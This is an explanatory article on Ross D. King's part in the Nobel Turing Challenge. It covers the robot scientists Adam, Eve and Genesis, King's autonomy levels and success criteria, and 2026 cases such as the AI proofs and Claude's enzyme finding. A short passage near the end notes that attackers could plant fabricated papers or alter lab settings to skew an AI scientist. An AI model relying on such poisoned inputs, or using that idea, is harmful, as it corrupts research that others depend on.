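# Ross D. King and the Nobel Turing Challenge to build AI scientists

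## The Nobel Turing Challenge and Ross King's part in it

The goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge is to build, by 2050, AI systems that make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality with little or no human help. Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist and AI researcher who heads Sony Computer Science Laboratories, proposed it. Ross D. King, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and at the University of Cambridge, helped him start it and has become one of its most active advocates. Before the challenge began, King and his colleagues had built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them by experiment, and then Eve, which searched for drugs.

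Both men call the machines they want "AI scientists". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines one as a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its beliefs, with a stated degree of autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't meet this definition, and a language model that writes a research paper may well not meet it either.

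### What the name asks for

People usually cite the goal as Kitano (2021) stated it in *Nobel Turing Challenge*. He called for AI scientists "capable of autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries", and he wanted them to "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". King's 2026 version keeps the 2050 date but changes the rest slightly. He asks for major discoveries, made with a high degree of autonomy, "at a level comparable with or superior to the best human scientists", some of them of Nobel quality.

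The goal therefore no longer includes winning a Nobel Prize. This change is smaller than it seems, because Kitano had already explained that the prize was a symbol meant to inspire people and start debate, and that the value lay in a machine that keeps making discoveries. King also calls the Nobel reference symbolic.

"Turing" refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), Kitano contrasted his proposal with this test because he wanted superhuman ability rather than humanlike answers. Five years later he returned to imitation and asked whether an AI scientist would pass the Feigenbaum test. In this variant, named after the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, the machine has to pass for an expert in some field. Kitano's example was Satoshi Nakamoto,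 the inventor of bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody knew who he was. A developer could similarly give an AI scientist a name and a researcher's identity number. Kitano would count the challenge as practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about confusing AI candidates with human ones.

King has little use for this half of the name. He wants AI scientists to make discoveries that survive experiment, replication or formal proof, and does not think they need to talk like scientists. He and Kitano may not disagree much in practice, since Kitano leaves open whether AI scientists will resemble human ones and rather hopes they will not. But a system that made a great discovery by a route no person would take, so that everyone could see a machine had done it, would fail the Feigenbaum test. On King's view, that failure would not matter.

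The format comes from RoboCup, the robot football contest that Kitano founded in the 1990s. The idea is to set a distant goal that is easy to picture and rely on the attempts to produce useful technology. RoboCup aims to build a team of autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the reigning World Cup winners by 2050, a deadline the Nobel Turing Challenge later adopted. Kitano valued the contest largely for its by-products. Kiva Systems, the warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, grew mostly out of technology from Cornell University's team, and machines from the contest's rescue league were used at the World Trade Center and Fukushima.

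A football match ends on a known day with a score, but no comparable event establishes that a discovery is of Nobel quality. The challenge therefore needs written criteria for success.

### Who started it, and when

Accounts of the origin disagree. The 2016 article in *AI Magazine* contains the core idea, a grand challenge to build an AI system whose discoveries would be worthy of a Nobel Prize. The first stage is limited to the biomedical sciences. The article does not include the name "Nobel Turing" or a deadline, and 2050 appears only as RoboCup's target.

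King dates the challenge from a workshop in London in February 2020 and writes that Kitano formulated the goal afterwards, in the 2021 paper, but the goal had been published before that paper. On 20 October 2020, Ayodeji Coker of the Office of Naval Research Global, the international arm of a US Navy research funder, gave a talk on what he called the Nobel Turing Initiative. The notice for the talk, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), already includes the 2050 date, the term "AI scientists", and the goal of making Nobel-quality discoveries at or above the level of the best human scientists. Kitano's paper came out eight months after the talk. King's 2026 wording is much closer to the notice than to the sentence in Kitano's paper, so he seems to be using the group's early formula. It is unclear who drafted it.

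In the acknowledgements of the 2021 paper, Kitano thanks King and Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, for working with him on "starting the challenge in reality". He also records a grant from the same naval office to the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which King and Kitano both list among their affiliations on a joint 2023 paper. The Nobel Prize target and the RoboCup model were Kitano's ideas, but King shares the credit for turning the challenge into an organised effort.

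The theory of discovery behind the challenge is also Kitano's, and King does not simply adopt it. The 2016 article starts from the limits of human researchers. More than a million papers appear each year, far more than anyone can read. Papers also omit details, which readers fill in from their own knowledge. Kitano's example is a sentence from a biology abstract in which a protein complex leaves the cell nucleus, with no mention of where it goes or whether every form of the complex leaves. Results that disagree with the majority are hard to judge, because most are errors but a few may be the start of something important.

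Kitano's remedy is to have machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, including the far-fetched ones. He argues that scientists prize the ability to ask the right question because time and money are short, and that this ability matters less if testing takes little of either.

The 2021 paper adds a reason to search without regard to importance. A major discovery may come after a series of dull ones, and a researcher who follows only promising leads will stop before reaching it. Kitano answers the objection that brute force is hopeless in a space this large by noting that AI researchers once said the same about chess. He then explains that science is harder than chess or Go because the space of hypotheses is open-ended and perhaps infinite, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and checking a hypothesis usually takes an experiment. He proposes to begin with one kind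 of hypothesis, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, and to automate the laboratory work.

That narrows the search, but the objection about the cost of experiments still applies. A Go program needs only computing to play against itself, while a yeast experiment has to wait for the culture to grow. King gives this objection more weight than Kitano does. He warns that a million software agents producing hypotheses could create a bottleneck in verification instead of speeding up science, and he wants AI scientists to choose experiments that distinguish among many explanations at once. He had built a machine that chose experiments this way long before the challenge existed.

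### Adam and Eve

King's early work applied machine learning to protein structure and then to drug design. He and his colleagues described Adam in papers published in 2004 and 2009. It was the first of what he called robot scientists, AI systems that use laboratory robots to run physical experiments. Adam studied "orphan" enzymes in the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which are enzymes that biologists believe are active in the cell but whose genes they have not identified.

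Adam's software stored background knowledge about yeast and a set of competing hypotheses as logical statements. It used these to choose an experiment whose outcome would help to tell the hypotheses apart. Each experiment tested whether a yeast strain grows when a particular nutrient is present or absent. If a strain that lacks a certain gene grows only when it receives a substance that the enzyme would normally help to make, the result supports the hypothesis that the gene encodes the enzyme. The robot ran the test, and the software interpreted the growth data, revised the probability of each hypothesis and chose the next experiment. This process is called a closed loop because the results of one experiment determine the next without human intervention.

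King calls his own system, Adam, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such cycles. Kitano agrees that it was the first closed-loop system for scientific discovery, but in 2016 he credited the project with only a "moderate level of discovery" within yeast genetics. In 2021 he described Adam and Eve as highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the procedure in detail.

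King's own survey supports much of this. He writes that Adam could choose only among growth experiments, and that people had specified in advance what it could do and measure. The dispute is only over whether choosing well among options set by others counts as "autonomous". The challenge's stated goal includes the words "highly autonomously", so the answer affects any estimate of how far along the field was when the challenge began.

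Eve, which King's group reported in 2015, applied the approach to early-stage drug discovery. It screened chemical compounds, learned from the results which ones looked promising, and chose the next batch accordingly. Kitano credits it with identifying TP-470, a compound first developed against cancer, as a possible treatment for malaria. Unlike Adam, which weighed explicit rival explanations, Eve could succeed by finding compounds that worked, without explaining why.

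King therefore sees Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse their own experiments within a domain fixed by people. In his view, self-driving laboratories have spread much further than AI scientists. At a meeting in Tokyo in 2024, King, who started the field, estimated that there were about a hundred robot scientists in the world, and complained that most of them optimise a product and do nothing to improve a theory. He added that most had not conclusively shown any saving in cost or time over human scientists.

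### The workshops

The London meeting of February 2020 consisted mainly of discussions and small-group sessions. A separate series of workshops, with its own numbering, began two years later. On 21 and 22 April 2022, Kitano's Systems Biology Institute and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) held *The 1st Workshop on Nobel Turing Challenge* (2022) online. Kitano opened it, and King followed with a talk on recent progress in robot scientists. The second workshop took place at the Kobe campus of the research institute RIKEN, and the third at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in July 2023. The programme of Carnegie Mellon University's *3rd Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2023) does not list King as an organiser or speaker.

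King played a central part in the next meeting, which the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a Swedish research programme, hosted at Rånäs Castle in Sweden from 3 to 6 October 2023. WASP lists him as an organiser alongside Kitano, the AI researcher Rocío Mercado of Chalmers University of Technology, and Bengt Nordén, a Chalmers chemist who had chaired the Nobel Committee for Chemistry. King also gave the welcome and was the contact for questions about content. According to the Chalmers announcement, *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future*, the participants would include two Nobel laureates in chemistry, Stefan Hell and Arieh Warshel, and Edward Feigenbaum, who holds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

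The detailed schedule, WASP's *Workshop Structure*, is mostly a list of questions, several of them fundamental to the challenge. Does success require artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities? Would separate components be enough, or do breakthroughs need one integrated system? What would make good intermediate challenges? Can people control AI agents that interact with one another autonomously? One session discussed the view, which the schedule attributes to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, that Nobel-quality science differs in kind from normal science. If so, steady improvement at routine research might never produce it. The schedule also gives the alternative view that science resembles chess. King takes this second view in his 2026 survey, where he places scientific ability on a continuum from routine work to the rare capacity to transform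 a field.

The notes on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reflect the time when they were written. They describe it as surprising that such systems work at all without an explicit model of the world. They also suggest that the models' tendency to make things up need not be a problem in science, because experiments test what is true. That is reasonable for hypotheses, but a made-up measurement or citation would do harm before any experiment exposed it.

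The schedule also contains two proposals for institutions. The first is an annual scientific prize open only to AI systems, for the most important discovery or invention that one of them had made. According to the note, machines can't win the original Nobel Prize because Alfred Nobel's will refers to "persons". It suggests that a large company or a foundation might fund the new prize, and that Sweden would be a fitting home. The challenge would be met when the AI prize went to research that people recognised as equal to or better than Nobel-winning work. The proposal is written in the first person, but the schedule is unsigned, so the "I" could be King, Kitano or someone else. In October 2023 the prize was still an item for discussion, and the Nobel Turing Challenge itself carries no award.

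The second proposal was a Nobel-Turing Federation, modelled on the one that runs RoboCup. It would give the effort a governing structure, share equipment, help form teams and coordinate funding across continents. The stated reason was that the community was "splintered". The workshop numbering supports this, since the Swedish schedule counts London as the first and the Japanese-led series starts again from 2022.

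That series continued with OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2024), in Tokyo in February, where King presented his third robot scientist, Genesis. Genesis is meant to build and improve a causal model of the yeast cell with thousands of parts. King expected that, once fully operational, it would run 1,000 hypothesis-led experimental cycles in parallel each day, at about a hundred times the efficiency of human researchers. These figures were design targets, and King said most existing systems were not yet more efficient than human researchers.

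The US National Academies also took up the idea, holding a workshop in Washington to prepare for an international grand challenge of this kind. The workshop agenda, *AI for Scientific Discovery*, lists Kitano as a speaker and Gil as a moderator. In March 2025 the Systems Biology Institute's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science* brought Indian and Japanese researchers together in Tokyo around Kitano's paper.

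### King's papers

The papers on Adam and Eve came before the challenge and supported the case for it with examples. The 2004 paper in *Nature* described the closed loop, and the title of the 2009 paper in *Science*, *The Automation of Science*, could also describe King's programme. The 2015 paper on Eve argued for cheaper and faster drug development, using neglected tropical diseases as the test.

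Once the challenge was under way, King turned to writing more broadly about AI in science. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extends the closed loop from single laboratories to fundamental science in general. King is listed last among its many authors, just after Kitano. The others include Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, an organiser of the Pittsburgh workshop, and Carla Gomes of Cornell, who spoke at the Washington workshop. In 2026 King co-wrote a review with Kramer, Cerrato and Džeroski for the journal *Machine Learning*. It covers work from equation discovery, the search for formulas that fit data, to autonomous discovery systems.

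King's fullest statement is the August 2026 survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. It begins with DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred molecular structures from chemical data, and ends with the Nobel Turing Challenge. King argues that machines can already perform the individual components of science, and that the central problem is integrating them into one system that can reason, run experiments and revise its conclusions. He also says progress towards the 2050 goal is ahead of schedule.

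## What would count as meeting the challenge

King's conditions for success apply to AI scientists, a term he defines strictly. He sorts current systems into four overlapping kinds. A scientific assistant helps with tasks such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out a multi-step research project on a computer, and may write up the results, but need not run anything in a laboratory. A self-driving laboratory, the kind of system that grew out of Eve, can find the best catalyst for a reaction without explaining why it is best. An AI scientist must also look for the explanation by testing rival hypotheses.

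A system's name doesn't settle whether it counts as an AI scientist. In 2024 Lu and colleagues released The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the code, writes a paper and puts it through simulated peer review. King classes it as an agentic system rather than an AI scientist, partly because it works only in software. This seems to conflict with his own definition, which accepts computational experiments as well as physical ones, and in machine learning running the code is the experiment. He also argues, more convincingly, that the program mostly varies existing code, so its findings remain incremental.

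### Six levels of autonomy

King measures autonomy by how much people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Runs only the calculations or searches that people request | Everything else, from the question to the conclusion |
| 1: task | Carries out one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
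| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and step in repeatedly to select or approve |
| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
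| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

Adam fits the description of Level 3. It chose and ran its growth tests and updated its hypotheses without human intervention between steps, but King's group had fixed the question, the type of experiment and the measurements. Adam also formed its own hypotheses, which is a Level 4 ability, but its domain was much too narrow for Level 4. King and Kitano's disagreement about Adam therefore looks mostly like a disagreement about the word "autonomy". King calls Level 3 a form of autonomy, while Kitano seems to reserve the word for higher levels.

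King asks for a "clearly documented high autonomy level" but doesn't say which level. Yolanda Gil, who helped Kitano start the effort, said in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* that an AI scientist would have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse, which means at least Level 4. Level 5 is probably more than King requires, since he wants people to keep setting the broad objectives of research.

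He also wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and the importance of the discoveries. A Level 3 system might discover something important while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results, and people may keep a very capable system under close supervision because its work is dangerous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure AI agents, defines autonomy as independence from the user but finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a system can look independent merely because it scores well.

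Scales differ too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses five levels, L0 to L4. Its top level is a closed loop, roughly King's Level 3, and the survey places The AI Scientist there. A claim of "Level 4" therefore means little unless the developer names the scale. The survey also marks the levels that developers have claimed without an outside check.

King's safeguard is a record of provenance that shows who or what chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, fixed the failures and interpreted the result. He weighs human interventions by their scientific importance. A system keeps its credit for autonomy if someone replaces a bottle of reagent, but loses credit if an expert quietly repairs its reasoning.

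### The nine criteria

King's criteria for the challenge each come with a kind of evidence that he would consider strong.

| Criterion | Question | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the claim hold up? | Independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | Did anyone already know the main idea? | A thorough search of earlier work and a record that predates the result |
| Autonomy | Which scientific decisions did the system make? | A complete log of interventions |
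| Generality | Does the ability carry over? | Good results in new fields, with new instruments and tasks |
| Efficiency | How much reliable knowledge does the system produce for its cost? | Comparison of the whole research cycle with people and other algorithms |
| Reproducibility | Do others reach the same conclusion? | Replication at other sites and by other methods |
| Explanation | Do people understand more? | A controlled study of human performance |
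| Safety | Did the system stay within its limits? | Adversarial tests, audits and incident records |
| Significance | How important is the result? | Judgement by independent experts and effects on later science |

King thinks the best evidence of discovery is a record, made before anyone knows the answer, of the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and the human contributions. This guards against a system that retrieves an answer from its training data and presents it as new. The method works well for known open problems but less well for accidental discoveries, because nobody can register a question that has not occurred to anyone, and a Level 5 system should be finding such questions. In those cases, a time-stamped log of the questions the system raised would probably be enough.

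Explanation is an unusually demanding criterion. King takes it from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who called machine learning "ultra-strong" only if it taught people something and measurably improved their performance. Human candidates for a Nobel Prize don't have to pass such a test. Muggleton and colleagues demonstrated ultra-strong machine learning in 2018 with a program that learned logical definitions. Participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples alone, but they could apply the program's definition to new cases.

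King seems to treat only some of the nine criteria as conditions of success. He says a qualifying system needs a new and important discovery, a decisive idea of its own, high and documented autonomy, compelling evidence, independent verification and a report that admits the limitations. The list omits efficiency, so a slow and expensive machine could presumably qualify. It also omits safety, but King writes elsewhere in the survey that a system that breaks legal, ethical or safety limits to get a correct result has failed as an AI scientist.

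King wants the achievement to be repeatable on more than one problem, so one striking result would not be enough. His stated aim is a continuing source of major discoveries. Repeatability also guards against chance, because a system that tests millions of hypotheses will find some impressive patterns by luck. King warns that anyone judging the evidence has to consider the whole search as well as the final result. He does not say whether the second discovery must also be of Nobel quality. If it must, the standard is higher than for people, since very few laureates have won twice.

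### Why no prize is needed, and what the committee looks for

The University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024) separates whether an AI system could count as a legal person from whether it could do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Only the second question matters to King. A prize would also be an awkward test for a goal with a deadline. Nobel committees wait until other scientists have tested and accepted an achievement, and original work often meets resistance first, as The Scientist's *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes* explains. A machine could make a great discovery in 2045 and still have no prize in 2050. King's criteria are also subject to some delay, because a discovery's effects on later science take years to appear.

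The committee's standards still help explain what "Nobel quality" means. Bengt Nordén, the former chair of the chemistry committee who helped organise the Swedish workshop, told Scientific American that a Nobel discovery is useful, has a rich impact, and opens a door to further scientific understanding. Uppsala University's *"It must be a game-changer"* (2025) takes its title from how Johan Åqvist, a member of the same committee since 2015, sums up the requirement.

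Nordén's criteria specify what King leaves to expert judgement under "significance". They don't cover who made the discovery or how, since a Nobel committee can assume that a person made it. Unlike King, Nordén requires a discovery to be useful.

The chemistry laureate Stefan Hell argues in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* that a truly creative scientist must recognise which findings are worthwhile and show how they will change science. If he is right, a system that makes a great discovery but needs people to point out its importance has done only part of the work. King might still count it as meeting the challenge if the decisive idea came from the machine.

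### AlphaFold

King classified AlphaFold in his survey, but neither he nor Kitano appears to have said publicly whether the AI results of autumn 2026 meet the challenge. The other judgments about these three cases come from an outsider applying King's criteria.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for building it. King classes AlphaFold as predictive AI that neither automates experiments nor revises its beliefs.

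AlphaFold clearly meets the criteria of correctness and significance. Other scientists can compare its predictions with structures they measure themselves, so reproducibility is not a serious problem. It probably does well on efficiency too, since its database covers more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold fails on autonomy. People posed the problem, selected the training data and defined success, which puts it at Level 1. Many of the structures it predicted were new, but the decisive ideas came from its designers. Its generality is limited, since even the later versions, which handle more kinds of molecules, only predict structures. It also gives no explicit theory of how proteins fold, although applying King's test of explanation would require studying what its users learn. Its safety is hard to judge from the prize or the predictions, but AlphaFold would fail the challenge either way.

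### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis is, roughly, that any algorithm for a certain standard logic problem needs a running time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had assumed it in many other results. Memon (2026), in *Tentative AI Breakthroughs in Mathematics*, reports that an OpenAI model produced 722 mathematical manuscripts, including work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a Millennium Prize.

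The lack of a Nobel Prize in mathematics should not disqualify a proof, because King accepts formal proof as evidence alongside experiment and asks for work comparable in importance to Nobel-winning research. The bigger obstacle is his definition of an AI scientist, which includes designing experiments and revising hypotheses in light of the results. A proof alone shows little of either. The disproof therefore looks like an important enough discovery, but the systems that made it may not yet be AI scientists in King's sense.

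The result is strongest on correctness and novelty, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, and experts would probably have noticed an earlier solution to such a famous problem. The disproof also meets the significance criterion because it affects so much other work. Anyone with the proof can recheck it, so the result is easier to reproduce than a laboratory finding. The 722 manuscripts suggest that the ability extends to many problems, but only within mathematics. These public reports do not provide enough information to judge efficiency, safety or the effect on human understanding.

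Autonomy is the difficult criterion, partly because people posed the problem. The machines could still get credit for the proof, because King assigns credit to whoever supplied the essential hypothesis or the decisive proof. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem either. But having people pose the problem does affect the autonomy level. A system that receives a famous problem and works out its own intermediate questions could be at Level 4. If staff chose the promising approaches and threw out the bad ones, it would be nearer Level 2. Telling which description is right would require a complete log of interventions.

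### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of the company's Claude model spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

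One of these, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

The narrow claim has good support. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that infected bacteria produce distinct RNA units from the repeats, so the repeats are active. But in early October nobody knew what the repeats did, and no experiment had shown that ART edits genes, so the criterion of explanation remains unmet. No independent replication appears to have been public by then either.

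The finding's novelty is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and his team had been sharing its research with the model, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately.

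King's rule for novelty is hard to apply here. He wants the search for earlier work to cover published sources and any other information available to the model. A literature search would miss Mestre's drafts, and outsiders cannot check whether the model had access to them. Novelty can't be judged until both sides' records are open to comparison.

Mestre also thinks that people and prior knowledge probably guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin makes a similar point and notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says that people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude noticed the odd repeats while reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond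 to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude spotted the pattern, and it is close to the kind of record King asks for. But human scientists ran the laboratory tests, so the system did not close the loop between hypothesis and experiment. Level 2 seems the safest rating for the project as a whole, even if the computer search ran much more independently.

Some people think the dispute over who discovered ART is misguided. An article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, reports the view that presenting an AI system as the discoverer is misleading because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. King partly agrees, since he describes modern science as the work of people, institutions, instruments and programs together. His log of interventions would still be useful on this view, because people could use it to divide the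 credit without naming a single discoverer.

The case is also weak on the remaining criteria. The search was fast, but King's measure of efficiency includes the laboratory work. A search within one family of enzymes shows little generality. Anthropic's laboratory handles no pathogens that infect people, which is reassuring but much less than the tests and audits that King wants for safety.

The significance of ART is not yet known. It might become useful and open a new field, as CRISPR did after biologists first noticed its strange repeats. But Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the gene-editing method, decades after that first observation. Even if ART proves as important as CRISPR, Claude's work so far corresponds to the first observation, not to the development of the method that won the prize.

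## King's argument that science is a good domain for AI

King expects machines to reach the Nobel standard partly because he thinks science suits AI better than most human work does. His 2026 survey opens with three reasons: science is abstract, its problems are narrow, and nature does not try to deceive anyone. An opinion piece for the University of Cambridge adds that a language model's false statements can serve as hypotheses. King also argues that scientific ability forms a continuum, with no gap that machines could not cross. King himself raises many of the best objections to these premises.

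### Science as an abstract game

King compares science with chess and Go, abstract games in which AI systems now beat the best human players. A scientific problem can take an equally abstract form, such as a set of logical statements or equations, as it did in Adam's work on yeast genetics.

But chess has fixed rules and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, while scientists can invent new kinds of experiment. The telescope, the microscope and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each made possible experiments that nobody could have listed beforehand. King accepts this, and writes that existing AI scientists all choose from a small set of actions that people defined for them.

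He also doubts that reinforcement learning, the method behind the strongest game programs, fits science well. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In science, it isn't obvious whether the agent is the robot, the software that selects experiments or the software that improves the theory. The reward is also unclear, since an experiment may take years, give an ambiguous result and have consequences that can't be reduced to a single number. King thinks active learning, in which a system picks the examples that will most improve its model, is a closer match.

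The game analogy works much better for mathematics, where a proof checker applies fixed rules and determines whether a proof is valid. The proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI can master abstract reasoning, but weaker evidence about laboratory science. As King points out, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model, but experiments are needed to show that the model describes the world.

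King has also changed his mind about what chess implies for human scientists. IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. According to WASP's notes for the 2023 workshop, centaur teams play better than computers alone, and human and AI scientists working together will probably outperform either alone for the foreseeable future. The notes are unsigned, but other passages from the same session reappear almost word for word in King's survey, so he probably wrote them.

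By 2026 King draws a different lesson from chess. A human contribution that helped when chess programs were imperfect may become useless or harmful as they improve, and he expects the same in science. He still predicts that the most capable scientific systems will combine people and machines for the foreseeable future, but he no longer bases this prediction on the chess result.

The experiments he cites are also evidence against assuming that people and AI do best together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 studies. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were particularly common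 in decision tasks, while gains were more likely in creative tasks.

Most of those studies involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams did better when they divided the work, although the analysis can't show that dividing it caused the improvement.

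The results differ greatly between tasks, which these averages don't show. The comparison is also demanding, because it measures the team against whichever partner turned out to be better, and on an unsolved problem nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Still, the results fit King's rule that authority should go to whoever has shown competence at the task. They don't support keeping a person involved at every step on the assumption that this must improve the science.

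### How much an AI scientist needs to know

King argues that science suits AI partly because its problems are narrow. AI programs used to struggle to work out which facts were relevant to a problem, which King, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, calls the "Cabbages and Kings" problem. He thinks science mostly avoids this because a system working on one scientific problem mainly needs to understand the scientific context and can ignore unrelated subjects such as vegetables and politics.

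Adam, for example, needed only knowledge about yeast. But its designers had decided in advance what was relevant, which isn't always possible. King's survey includes a counterexample from 1986, when Don Swanson connected two bodies of medical research that did not refer to each other. One associated Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, with thick blood, and the other showed that fish oil makes blood less thick. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A system confined to research on Raynaud's syndrome would have missed the idea.

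Four months before the survey came out, King sounded less sure. In Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), he imagined a machine that was a genius at physics but knew nothing of poetry or history, and said he did not know whether that would be enough. His interviewer felt it would not, "because everything's so interlinked". King replied that people used to think the same about chess, and that human intuition is not very good at such questions. As an example, he said he had assumed that language models would need a deep internal model of the world, or even a body, and was surprised by their success.

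Whether a narrow system is enough may depend on the task. Such a system may be able to solve a problem that someone has already framed. Choosing an important problem, or noticing that the framing is wrong, takes wider knowledge, and King lists both among the things people still do better. On his autonomy scale, a system can lack any knowledge outside its domain at Level 3 but not at Level 5.

The challenge's meetings have not settled whether that wider knowledge amounts to artificial general intelligence, and Scientific American still listed this among their open questions in October 2025. Swanson's idea required broad knowledge of medicine but not of politics or poetry, so broad knowledge of the sciences may be enough for many discoveries. Language models already have much of that knowledge, but they are unreliable. King warns that their apparent understanding can disappear after a small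 change in wording. The original reason for preferring narrow problems, that AI lacked general knowledge, is therefore much weaker now. A better reason today is that people can check a system's work more easily on a narrow problem.

### Nature does not set out to deceive

King argues that experimental science is a good domain for AI because "nature is honest". The physical world may be hard to understand and the data may be noisy, but it doesn't try to fool the scientist. In business, politics and war, an AI system may face opponents who want to mislead it. King's premise is true of yeast and crystals, though it doesn't extend to research that relies on what people report about themselves.

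Even an honest world reaches the scientist through instruments. King describes a measurement with the equation

z = g(q, s, e) + ε

where z is the signal from the instrument, q the quantity that the scientist wants to know, s the state of the instrument, e the environment and ε the remaining error. The scientist sees only z. If the instrument drifts, s changes, and a system that ignores the drift will mistake it for a change in q. Repeating the measurement averages out random errors but leaves the drift in place. A second instrument that works on a different physical principle is more useful.

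A failed prediction is ambiguous too. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so a failure does not show which of them is wrong. Suppose Adam predicts that a yeast strain will grow if given a certain nutrient, and the strain doesn't grow. The hypothesis about the gene may be false, but the robot may also have dispensed too little of the nutrient, or the culture may have been contaminated.

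King treats this as a practical problem of diagnosis. The system can run a positive control, meaning a test that should succeed if the equipment works, or repeat the experiment on other machines. It can then compare how probable the result would be under each explanation. Sometimes the most informative next experiment tests the equipment instead of the theory. This is a good answer when the possible faults are already known. It is less helpful when the false assumption is one nobody has thought to question. For such cases, King suggests little more than keeping a register of unexplained results until a pattern appears.

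People, unlike nature, do deceive, and an AI scientist learns a great deal from the papers and databases they produce. King warns that attackers could plant fabricated papers or data to skew its hypotheses. They could also break into an automated laboratory and slightly change a temperature or concentration, which might invalidate years of work.

Experiments offer some protection against false papers. King describes a 2022 study in which Roper and colleagues used Eve to test claims from the cancer literature in experiments on breast-cancer cells, run by two different teams. They found significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable and that 22 were reproducible or robust under changed conditions. But checking the literature this way is slow and expensive, and it takes up laboratory time that is also needed to test new ideas.

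### Hallucinations as hypotheses

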